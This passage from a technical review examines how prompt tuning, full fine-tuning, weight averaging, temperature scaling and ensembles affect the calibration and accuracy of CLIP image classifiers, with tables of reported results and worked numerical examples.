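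CoOp had by far the worst calibration on new classes. Its accuracy there was lower than the zero-shot model's (68.3% compared with 74.3%), but this does not explain all of its calibration error. If CoOp was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was also higher, at about 81% compared with at most 79% for the zero-shot model.

On new classes, the three methods that use the original CLIP as a reference had an ECE close to that of the zero-shot model. KgCoOp's ECE was slightly lower than the zero-shot model's in both studies that measured the latter. CoCoOp and MaPLe were somewhat worse calibrated.

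Wang and colleagues and Sharifdeen and colleagues both find that tuned models are usually underconfident on the classes they were trained on. Tuning with CoOp raised accuracy on these classes from 69.5% to 81.0%, and confidence does not always rise as much as accuracy. This is probably why KgCoOp was well calibrated on new classes but poorly calibrated on trained ones. It stays close to the original CLIP, which limits confidence on both, but accuracy rises sharply only on the trained classes.

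The results also depend on training settings. Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.95% for CoOp on trained classes, less than half the later study's figure. Most of the difference comes from the aircraft dataset, where they measured 5.56% and the later study measured 25.70%. The two studies used different learning rates and batch sizes, which may also explain their disagreement about ProDA. Their zero-shot figures are almost identical on every dataset, so they probably weren't measured independently.

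### Results on shifted images

Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, tuned CLIP on 16 images from each ImageNet class and tested it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. These are averages over the four sets, in per cent:

| Method | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | ECE, ViT-B/16 | ECE, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.15 | 4.78 | 7.18 |
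| CoOp | 58.41 | 6.61 | 10.97 |
| CoCoOp | 59.74 | 4.83 | 7.69 |
| MaPLe | 60.07 | 4.13 | – |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.61 | 7.82 | 15.45 |
| TaskRes | 58.01 | 7.52 | 11.25 |

Murugesan and colleagues conclude that popular ways of adapting CLIP substantially worsen its calibration under shift. CoOp and the adapters did, but CoCoOp hardly changed the ECE of the ViT-B/16 model and MaPLe lowered it.

Much of the increase in calibration error with CoOp comes from ImageNet-A. With ViT-B/16, CoOp raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on that set from 8.41% to 14.41%. On the other three sets, its mean ECE was 4.0%, compared with 3.6% for the zero-shot model. On ImageNet-R, CoOp lowered the ECE from 3.56% to 0.64%. The zero-shot model was probably underconfident on that set, so CoOp's higher confidence improved calibration.

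Sharifdeen and colleagues tested only MaPLe on these sets, without a zero-shot model. MaPLe's ECE was 3.14% on ImageNet-V2, 3.94% on ImageNet-Sketch, 2.52% on ImageNet-A and 3.14% on ImageNet-R, an average of 3.19%. They label these results as trained classes and give a second table for new classes, with an average of 3.14%. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each have the same ECE in both tables, although trained and new classes should contain different images, so the split is unreliable here.

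### Text embeddings and logit gaps

Wang and colleagues linked CoOp's overconfidence on new classes to a change in the text embeddings. When they plotted the embeddings for a texture dataset in two dimensions, tuning had opened a clear gap between the trained and new classes. To measure this for a single class, they took the distances from its text embedding $w$ to the $K$ nearest embeddings of trained classes, $w_1, \dots, w_K$, and defined its proximity as

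$$P(w) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert w - w_j \rVert\Bigr)$$

On the car dataset, new classes with lower proximity tended to have higher confidence and higher ECE.

The softmax for the new classes depends only on the gaps between their own logits, so distance from the trained classes does not raise confidence by itself. But the learned vectors can widen these gaps, because training favours vectors that separate the correct trained class from the others, and the same vectors then precede the new class names. If "dog" and "cat" are new classes, a wider gap between their logits makes the model more confident in its choice, whether or not it is right. For trained classes, the labels at least push the wider gaps towards the right answers.

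Murugesan and colleagues give a related explanation for both prompts and adapters. They found that in the models whose calibration got worse, tuning increased the logit range, which is the difference between an image's highest and lowest logits. The length of the logit vector, which earlier researchers had blamed for overconfidence, shrank. Length is a poor indicator of overconfidence because adding the same number to every logit changes the length but not the range or the probabilities.

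The range of the logits is still only a rough guide to confidence, which depends far more on the gap between the top two. If the logits are 28, 25 and 10, lowering the last one to 5 widens the range from 18 to 23 but barely changes the probabilities.

More direct evidence comes from Sharifdeen and colleagues, who constrained the text embeddings during training. They added a penalty for changes in the mean and the covariance of the trained classes' embeddings:

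$$L_{\text{mom}} = \lVert \tilde\mu - \mu_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\Sigma - \Sigma_0 \rVert_F^2$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings after tuning, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those of the original CLIP. The covariance describes how far the embeddings spread around their mean in each direction. The penalty lets individual classes move as long as the overall position and spread stay about the same.

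The method adds a second penalty on the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. It favours margins that are large on average and similar across images. This is meant to reduce underconfidence on trained classes, but it can raise confidence in wrong answers on new classes.

An experiment with MaPLe on new classes separates the two effects. The average ECE over ten datasets was 6.15% without either penalty and 4.48% with both. The paper reports an average of 5.09% for the margin penalty alone, but the ten values it lists average 6.15%, so this penalty apparently did not reduce average ECE on new classes. The improvement came when the researchers also constrained the embeddings, which supports the view that movement of the text embeddings causes overconfidence. However, the constraint keeps the model closer to the original CLIP in general, so the experiment does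 not isolate the effect of spread.

### Corrections for tuned models

Ordinary temperature scaling does not fix miscalibration on new classes. If a model is underconfident on the trained classes, a temperature fitted on them raises its confidence on all classes, including new ones. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, temperature scaling increased KgCoOp's ECE on new classes from 4.36% to 8.49%.

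Their own method, distance-aware calibration, corrects each new class separately and needs only the class names:

1. Compute the proximity of the new class to its five nearest trained classes, using the tuned prompts.
2. Do the same with the original prompts.
3. Divide the first proximity by the second.
4. Whenever the model predicts this class, multiply all the logits by the result before the softmax.

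Suppose tuning increases a class's average distance from 0.6 to 0.9. The ratio is $e^{-0.9}/e^{-0.6}$, or 0.74. Multiplying the logits by this ratio shrinks a gap of 5 between the top two to 3.7, which lowers a two-class confidence from 0.993 to 0.976.

This correction reduced CoOp's ECE on new classes from 13.84% to 7.00%, removing nearly three quarters of the increase over the zero-shot model. The gains for the other methods were smaller, and Lv and colleagues could not reproduce all of them. In their tests, the correction lowered ECE for MaPLe but raised it for CoCoOp, KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC. The correction also cannot account for a change in image style, because it does not alter predictions of trained classes.

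Sample-adaptive logit scaling, from Murugesan and colleagues, does work on shifted images. For each image, it computes the logits of both the tuned model and the original CLIP, then rescales the tuned logits to have the original range. This amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every image:

$$T = \frac{\text{range of the tuned logits}}{\text{range of the original logits}}$$

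If the tuned logits have a range of 20 and the original logits have a range of 16, $T$ is 1.25, and a gap of 5 between two tuned logits becomes 4. The method needs no labels. CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the only extra work is comparing the image with a second set of text embeddings. MaPLe also changes the image embeddings, so it requires a second pass through the image encoder.

On the four ImageNet shift sets, this scaling lowered CoOp's ECE with ViT-B/16 from 6.61% to 4.90%, close to the zero-shot model's 4.78%. It lowered CLIP-Adapter's ECE from 7.82% to 4.38%, but reversed only about half of the increase in ECE caused by TaskRes. Matching the original range also restores the original model's calibration errors. On ImageNet-R, where CoOp had been almost perfectly calibrated, the scaling raised its ECE from 0.64% to 2.73%.

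Lv and colleagues also use the original CLIP's logits, but base the correction on the logit shift, the average change in an image's logits. The correction lowers confidence more when the shift is larger, and raises it slightly when the shift is very small. It lowered the average ECE of five prompt-tuning methods from 5.31% to 4.19% on new classes and from 4.22% to 3.27% on shifted ImageNet images. These figures depend on an extra step that strengthens the larger corrections. Without it, PromptSRC's ECE on new classes rose from 4.29% to 4.71%.

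The two penalties from Sharifdeen and colleagues, which require retraining the prompts, recovered the most calibration on new classes. They reduced CoOp's ECE from 12.45% to 4.79% on new classes and from 6.35% to 2.93% on trained classes, using only the original training images and text embeddings. The researchers chose the strength of the penalties partly from results on the new classes of three of the test datasets, which could make the method look better than it is. On the other eight datasets, CoOp's ECE on new classes still fell from 13.9% to 5.0%.

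### Comparison with full fine-tuning

Prompt tuning can leave a model about as poorly calibrated as full fine-tuning does. Wang and colleagues compared CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, with FLYP, which updates all the weights of both encoders, on the new classes of the same 11 datasets. The mean ECE was 13.84% for CoOp and 13.27% for FLYP. CoOp was better calibrated on cars, aircraft and scenes, and FLYP on textures, satellite images and human actions. The other six prompt-tuning methods in the study had ECEs between 3.84% and 6.29%, so how a method constrains training seems to matter more than how many parameters it changes.

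No similar comparison seems to exist for shifts in image style. CoOp raised the ECE of ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet shift sets by about 40%, whereas standard fine-tuning tripled it in experiments by Oh and colleagues. But CoOp trained on 16 images per class, while Oh and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set, so CoOp's smaller increase could be due to less training rather than to the frozen weights.

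## Whether averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights restores calibration

Averaging the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model and its fine-tuned version recovers part of the calibration lost in fine-tuning. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, averaging lowered the ECE of a standard fine-tuned model on shifted data from 0.219 to 0.121, two thirds of the way back to the zero-shot model's 0.074. It recovered much less with two other fine-tuning methods. Averaging improves accuracy on shifted data more reliably than it improves confidence, and at least half of the fall in ECE seems to come from the extra accuracy.

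### How weight interpolation works

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed the method under the name WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). It starts from a zero-shot model with parameters $\theta_0$ and a fine-tuned version of it with parameters $\theta_1$, and builds a third model with the parameters

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

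The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The formula applies to each weight separately, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The zero-shot classifier uses the text embeddings of the class names as its final layer, so it has a counterpart for every weight in the fine-tuned classifier. Averaging needs no further training and produces a single model that runs as fast as either original.

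The effect on confidence is easiest to follow when fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer. Let $g(x)$ be the features of an image $x$, and let $W_0$ and $W_1$ be the final layers of the two models. The logits of the averaged model are

$$g(x)^\top\bigl[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1$$

Averaging the weights therefore gives the same result as averaging the two models' logits. Suppose the zero-shot model favours class A by 2 logits and the fine-tuned model favours class B by 6. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model favours B by 2 logits, with a confidence of 0.88 instead of the fine-tuned model's 0.998. It predicts A only if $\alpha$ is below 0.25.

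If the zero-shot model had also favoured B by 2 logits, the average would favour B by 4, with a confidence of 0.98. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most on images where the two models disagree. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because it shrinks the fine-tuned model's 6-logit gap by the same factor whatever the zero-shot model predicts.

In an invented test of 100 two-class images, the fine-tuned model always favours its prediction by 6 logits. The zero-shot model favours the same class by 2 logits on 70 images, and the fine-tuned model is right on 63 of those. On the other 30, the zero-shot model favours the other class by 2 logits, and the fine-tuned model is right on 12. Averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps every prediction, so accuracy stays at 75%, while average confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.95. The averaged model is still overconfident by 0.20, but 18 of its 25 errors are now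 among the 30 images where the two models disagree, and its confidence is lower on those images.

Averaging is less effective against uniform growth of the logits, which is one likely cause of overconfidence after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had only doubled every logit, the average at $\alpha = 0.5$ would have logits 1.5 times their original size. Only $\alpha = 0$, the pretrained model, would remove the growth completely, whereas dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 would remove it while keeping the fine-tuned model.

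### Why averaging every layer can work

Full fine-tuning changes all the layers of the image encoder, and the output of a network with several layers is not a linear function of its weights. The average of two networks can therefore perform much worse than either one. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$ returns its input unchanged when both weights are 1, and also when both are −1. Averaging these two networks gives one with both weights at 0, which returns 0 for every input. Similarly, if two real networks are trained from different random weights, their average usually classifies no better than chance.

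The problem is much smaller when the weights stay close together. If fine-tuning moves the tiny network's weights from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 1.1, the pretrained network multiplies its input by 1 and the fine-tuned network multiplies it by 1.32. The network with averaged weights multiplies it by 1.155, close to the midpoint of 1.16.

Wortsman and colleagues found that error stays low along the straight line between the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model and those of its fine-tuned version. Researchers had already observed this between two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. On ImageNet and all five shifted test sets, every model on the line was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two original models' accuracies. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) reports that a zero-shot ViT-B/16 classified 58.4%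 of shifted images correctly and the fine-tuned version 53.7%, a mean of 56.1%. The model with their averaged weights classified 63.0% correctly.

For some fine-tuned models, there is a barrier on the path back to the pretrained weights, where the error rises. Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) found in *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* that averaging improved accuracy on shifted data more when there was no barrier. Smaller learning rates and fine-tuning without data augmentation also led to lower error on shifted data.

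These results concern accuracy, and calibration does not necessarily follow the same pattern. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, the averaged model had a higher ECE on ImageNet than either of the two models that were averaged.

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) analysed a simplified network in which one layer selects features and the next turns them into logits. When the weights of two such models are averaged in both layers, a feature that both models use keeps its full influence. A feature that only one model uses has its weight halved in each layer, so it keeps a quarter of its influence. Averaging the models' logits instead would leave it with half.

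Lin and colleagues use this to explain why averaged weights are often more accurate under shift than averaged outputs. They conjecture that the models are more likely to share reliable features, such as an animal's shape, than unreliable ones, such as the background. By the same arithmetic, averaging weights should lower confidence more than averaging logits wherever the two models rely on different features. This is an inference from the simplified network, and CLIP partly counteracts the drop in confidence by rescaling its embeddings to length 1.

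### Gains in accuracy

For the largest CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues tested, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gave higher accuracy than either model alone on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets.

| Model (ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images) | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
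| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The figures for shifted data are means over the same five test sets that Oh and colleagues used. On six other shifts, including satellite images from different regions and video frames, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by between 1.7 and 23.2 points, and it lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points. The method also worked on three models other than CLIP, one of which was pretrained without image-text pairs.

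Averaging also makes accuracy depend less on training settings. With a ViT-B/16, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A test on ImageNet alone could not have identified the better setting. After averaging, even the less robust model reached high accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted data.

Researchers still use weight interpolation. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 546 wildlife cameras, in which a model trains on a camera's past images and then classifies its future ones. The paper lists this method among three corrections for changes over time. Such changes can make simple fine-tuning harmful. Across 20 cameras, simple fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from the zero-shot model's 75.8%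 to 53.2%. The benchmark measures accuracy averaged over species, so it does not test calibration.

### Calibration before and after averaging

Oh and colleagues measured calibration directly. They averaged the weights of CLIP's zero-shot ViT-B/16 with those of models from the three fine-tuning methods whose damage to calibration they had measured earlier: standard fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP. The last column shows how far averaging reversed the rise in ECE under distribution shift.

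| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet ECE, before | ImageNet ECE, after | Shifted ECE, before | Shifted ECE, after | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.219 | 0.121 | 67% |
| LP-FT | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 10% |
| FLYP | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 28% |

None of the averaged models was as well calibrated under shift as the zero-shot model. The best of them was about as well calibrated as the standard fine-tuned model after temperature scaling, which had an ECE of 0.126 under shift.

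For standard fine-tuning, the recovery was similar on all five test sets, from 62% on ObjectNet to 73% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-Sketch, a typical case, averaging lowered the ECE from 0.254 to 0.139.

ECE can fall because a model becomes less confident or because it becomes more accurate. We can estimate how much each contributed from the accuracies in the same study if we again assume that all of the calibration error is overconfidence, so that average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

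| Fine-tuning method | Shifted accuracy, before | Shifted accuracy, after | Estimated confidence, before | Estimated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.5% | 62.4% | 79% | 74% |
| LP-FT | 59.9% | 61.6% | 75% | 76% |
| FLYP | 59.4% | 63.4% | 78% | 79% |

For standard fine-tuning, about half of the improvement came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence. For the other two methods, confidence appears to have risen slightly, so higher accuracy would account for the whole improvement. (The paper gives two accuracies for LP-FT, and its estimated confidence rises whichever one is used.) Users benefit from higher accuracy either way, but these figures do not support the idea that averaging generally restores the zero-shot model's lower confidence.

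The form of the classifier may explain why FLYP's confidence did not fall. FLYP has no separate final layer and classifies by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embeddings, so the logits do not shrink if averaging shortens the embeddings. Standard fine-tuning trains a final layer whose weights can grow, and averaging can partly reverse that growth. Testing this guess would require comparing the sizes of the logits before and after averaging.

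LP-FT may have recovered little because of how $\alpha$ was chosen. Averaging left nearly all of its results almost unchanged. Its ECE on ImageNet-V2, for example, went from 0.0894 to 0.0895. This would happen if $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the averaged weights would then be almost the same as the fine-tuned ones. Zhu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ differently, and in their experiments averaging raised LP-FT's accuracy under shift by 5.7 points, compared with less than 2 points here.

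Oh and colleagues also averaged the pretrained weights with those of a model fine-tuned using CaRot, their own method, which damages calibration very little. ECE on the shifted data stayed at 0.079 while accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.8%, so averaging can improve accuracy without improving calibration. It also lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Choosing the mixing coefficient

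For each method, Oh and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet. This avoids using labels from the shifted test sets, which a user would not normally have. But LP-FT already had a lower ImageNet ECE than the zero-shot model, so this rule gave little reason to move $\alpha$ away from 1, even though LP-FT was overconfident on shifted data.

The published figures do not quite fit the rule. The averaged FLYP model has an ImageNet ECE of 0.077, while the fine-tuned and zero-shot models have 0.064 and 0.057. A search over the full range from 0 to 1 would have chosen one of those two instead. Oh and colleagues may have searched a narrower range or chosen $\alpha$ using different images. Either way, they report results for only one way of choosing $\alpha$, and another value might have restored more of the calibration.

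Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy along the whole path between a zero-shot and a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16. These are some of their results:

| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 68.7% | 80.1% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 63.0% |
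| 0.6 | 82.4% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 82.5% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 60.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 58.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 53.7% |

Accuracy on ImageNet is highest at 0.7 to 0.8, and mean accuracy on the shifted sets is highest at 0.4. Someone who picks 0.7 because it is best on ImageNet gives up 2.9 points on shifted data. Picking 0.4 instead gives up 2 points on ImageNet. (The introduction to the paper names 0.5 and 0.3 as the best values, but those figures match its results for averaging the two models' outputs.)

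The best value also depends on the kind of shift. It was 0.7 on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the set most like it. On the other four sets it was between 0.2 and 0.4, so the averaged model should take less from fine-tuning as the test images become less like ImageNet.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend a mixing coefficient of 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will classify. In this series, accuracy at 0.5 is 0.8 points below the best on ImageNet and 0.5 points below the best on the shifted sets. A coefficient of 0.5 is a safer choice than the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, because between 0.6 and 0.8 accuracy barely changes on ImageNet but falls by 3 points on shifted data.

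The best $\alpha$ for calibration is probably also lower under shift than on ImageNet. The fine-tuned model's confidence falls too little under shift, so an average that is close to that model and well calibrated on ImageNet would still be overconfident on sketches.

An average with a small $\alpha$ might be better calibrated than the zero-shot model. At $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy on shifted data was 4 points higher than the zero-shot model's. If the zero-shot model is overconfident and averaging raises its confidence by less than 4 points, the overconfidence shrinks. Measuring ECE on shifted data at each value of $\alpha$ would show whether this happens.

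### A different mixture for each image

If the best $\alpha$ depends on how unusual an image is, a single value for all images is a compromise. Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed Variance Reduction Fine-tuning (VRF), which sets the mixture separately for each image. It mixes the two models' probabilities instead of their weights, so it has to run both models.

The method starts by collecting the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model does not. For a new image, it measures the distance $d$ between the image's features and a near neighbour in this collection. The fine-tuned model then gets the weight

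$$\omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-a)/b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen on held-out ImageNet images. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.6$, an image at a distance of 0.5 gives the fine-tuned model a weight of 0.84, and one at a distance of 1.6 gives it 0.46. The images closest to the collection were mostly of closely related animal species, which fine-tuning had taught the model to tell apart. The most distant ones were tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

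The reasoning behind the method treats each model's probability as the true probability plus a random error. If the errors of the two models are independent, the mixture with the smallest error variance gives the fine-tuned model the weight

$$\frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1}$$

where $V_0$ is the variance of the zero-shot model's error and $V_1$ that of the fine-tuned model's. If the zero-shot model's variance is three times as large on an image, the fine-tuned model should get a weight of 0.75. Independence is a strong assumption for two models with the same starting weights, but Zhu and colleagues found the same relationship between distance and ideal weight when they allowed the errors to be correlated.

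VRF reached 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.8% on shifted data. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 82.5% and 60.6% for weight interpolation at $\alpha = 0.7$, a value they chose by ImageNet accuracy. But in their own measurements, weight interpolation at $\alpha = 0.6$ reached 82.4% and 61.9%, so the advantage of VRF over averaged weights in this experiment disappears with a slightly smaller $\alpha$. Averaging also needs only one model. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether using a separate mixture for each image would also improve calibration.

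### When the fine-tuned model dominates the average

The fine-tuned model's overconfidence can also make the averaged model less accurate. Lin and colleagues noticed that the averaged model is often right on images that both original models get wrong. They explain this with an example in which the first of three classes is correct. One model relies partly on the background and produces the logits (0.4, 0.6, 0). The other relies partly on the animal's fur and produces (0.4, 0, 0.6). Because the two models favor different wrong classes, averaging their logits gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the correct class scores highest.

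This correction fails if the second model is more confident. Multiplying its logits by 5 gives (2, 0, 3), which leaves its prediction unchanged, but the average becomes (1.2, 0.3, 1.5) and predicts the third class. In this example, an equal average works only if neither model's logits more than double relative to the other's. With the enlarged logits, lowering $\alpha$ to between about 0.1 and 0.28 gives the correct class again.

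Lin and colleagues turned the example into a theoretical model. Each classifier uses two reliable features and three unreliable ones. Under a severe shift, an unreliable feature points to any particular wrong class with a probability of 0.3. All three must point to the same wrong class to outweigh the two reliable features, which has a probability of 2.7%. Combining two classifiers with different features lowers this probability to at most 1.1%, because at least five of the six unreliable features must then point to the same wrong class. If one classifier's logits are more than five times too large, it dominates the combination, and accuracy under the same shift falls by more than 3.4 points.

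Real fine-tuned models show the same kind of imbalance. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was 37% accurate, but its average confidence was above 70%. Its confidence there stayed above 60% even after temperature correction on ImageNet.

Lin and colleagues propose BANG (balanced averaging), which limits overconfidence during fine-tuning and then averages the weights as usual. It can limit overconfidence through label smoothing or through mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

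| Fine-tuning before averaging | ImageNet, averaged | Shifted, fine-tuned only | Shifted, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (WiSE-FT) | 81.7% | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Label smoothing | 82.1% | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 81.5% | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Both (BANG) | 81.6% | 56.6% | 64.9% |

BANG with both techniques was 1.9 points more accurate on shifted data than ordinary weight interpolation. Most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by 6 points. On the other four sets, the average gain was about 1 point.

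Something other than better calibration could also explain the gain, since mixup had already made the fine-tuned model 3 points more accurate on shifted data before averaging. Ordinary data augmentation does not seem to explain it. Flipping, rotating or recolouring the training images changed the averaged model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points and did not reduce overconfidence.

Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments to isolate the effect of confidence. Accuracy stayed at 63.0% when they reduced the influence of only the fine-tuned model's final layer, but it rose to 64.1%, more than half the way to BANG's 64.9%, when they reduced the influence of the whole fine-tuned network. They take this as evidence that the averaged model benefits from better calibration.

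However, the formula for the second experiment is weight interpolation with a smaller $\alpha$. They also chose the best $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5 for each shifted test set, using its labels. Picking the best value in that range for each set gives nearly the same result in the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, raising mean accuracy from 63.0% to 63.9%. The experiment therefore shows that the fine-tuned model has too much influence at $\alpha = 0.5$ on most shifted sets, but not that overconfidence is the reason, because a fine-tuned model with poorer features for sketches should also get less weight.

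Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence in images that the zero-shot model classifies correctly and the fine-tuned model does not. They compared the two models' margins on these images, where the margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of a wrong class. After standard fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's negative margin was on average larger in size than the zero-shot model's positive margin. After fine-tuning with label smoothing and mixup, the zero-shot model's margin was larger. The share of all images on which averaging corrected such a mistake rose from 10.6% to 13.4%.

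### Two different measures of confidence

Wortsman and colleagues seem to contradict this account. They found that the zero-shot model has larger margins than the fine-tuned one under shift, and smaller margins on ImageNet. If so, the average should automatically favour whichever model suits the images better. On every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, the zero-shot model did override the fine-tuned one more often than the reverse.

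Both results can be true because they come from different models and measures. Wortsman and colleagues studied classifiers in which only the final linear layer was fine-tuned. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which can change the model's features and make it overconfident in many more ways.

The two papers also define the margin differently. Wortsman and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits, while Lin and colleagues used probabilities. With 1,000 classes, one model can have a larger gap between its top two logits than another and still be less confident. Suppose one model's top logit is 3 above the next one and 5 above the other 998. Together those 998 classes get most of the probability, so the model's confidence is only 0.13. Another model's top logit is 2 above the next one and 15 above the rest, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Averaging the two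 models' logits equally would give more weight to the first model's preference between its top two classes, even though the second model is far more confident.

Logit gaps are the right measure for a linear head, because averaging its weights is the same as averaging logits. For a fully fine-tuned network, neither measure determines the result exactly, since averaging also changes the features. Accuracy at different values of $\alpha$ is a better guide there, and by that measure the imbalance usually seems modest. In the series by Zhu and colleagues, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raised mean accuracy on shifted data by only 0.5 points. The effect was larger on ImageNet-A, where the fine-tuned model was most overconfident and lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.3 added 2.4 points.

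## Temperature scaling, output ensembles and changed training as alternatives

Weight averaging has three main alternatives: fitting a temperature after fine-tuning, averaging the outputs of two models, and changing the fine-tuning itself. Fitting a temperature takes the least compute and lowers calibration error on shifted data about as much as weight averaging does, but it cannot improve accuracy. Output ensembles improve accuracy but take twice as much compute to run, and their confidence can be too low. CaRot, a fine-tuning method, comes closest to the zero-shot model's calibration, but most of its advantage over simpler methods disappears when a temperature is fitted to each model.

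Oh and colleagues tested most of these remedies on CLIP's ViT-B/16. The figures are averages over their five shifted test sets.

| Model | What the remedy needs | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 58.4% | 0.074 |
| Standard fine-tuning | – | 57.5% | 0.219 |
| Standard, with one temperature | Held-out labelled images | 57.5% | 0.126 |
| Standard, with weight averaging | Zero-shot weights and held-out labelled images | 62.4% | 0.121 |
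| Lipsum-FT | A new training run | 61.0% | 0.091 |
| CaRot | A new training run | 62.6% | 0.079 |

### One temperature for every image

Oh and colleagues chose each model's temperature by its ECE on ImageNet and then used the same temperature on the shifted sets.

| Test set | Standard, before | Standard, after | LP-FT, before | LP-FT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
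| ImageNet-V2 | 0.147 | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.051 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.116 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.254 | 0.141 | 0.166 | 0.103 |
| ObjectNet | 0.275 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.143 |
| Mean of the shifted sets | 0.219 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.098 |

(The same table in the paper has identical figures for the zero-shot model and FLYP, so at least one of those rows must be a mistake.)

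Temperature scaling calibrated the LP-FT model much better on shifted data than weight averaging, which only reduced the model's ECE to 0.140. The two methods worked about equally well for the standard fine-tuned model, but weight averaging also made that model 5 points more accurate on shifted data.

The temperature nearly fixed calibration on ImageNet-R but left a large error on ObjectNet, because the right temperature depends on how far accuracy falls relative to the logits. Suppose a two-class model separates its logits by 4 on ordinary photographs and is right 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 gives it a confidence of 0.88, which matches its accuracy. On sketches, the gap between the logits shrinks to 3 and accuracy falls to 62%. The same temperature then gives a confidence of 0.82, which is 0.20 too high. A temperature of about 6 would correct the confidence on sketches, but it would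 lower the confidence on photographs to 0.66.

A single temperature transferred better for zero-shot CLIP models, which had not been trained on ImageNet. Lv and colleagues correct the confidence for each image separately instead of using a fixed temperature.

### Averaging the outputs of two calibrated models

The researchers behind the feature distortion theory also proposed a way to combine two models without touching their weights. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, start from a standard model, which is better on ID data, and a robust model, which is better on shifted data. The method has two steps:

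1. For each model, find the temperature at which its average confidence on held-out ID images equals its accuracy there.
2. Run both models on each new image and average their probabilities.

It needs no shifted data and few labels. Kumar and colleagues used 500 labelled examples per dataset, fewer than one per class for ImageNet.

They tested it on eleven natural shifts, such as satellite data from new regions, new animal species and new image styles. For seven of them, the standard model was a fully fine-tuned network, and the robust model was either a linear probe on the same pretrained features or zero-shot CLIP.

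| Model | Average ID accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
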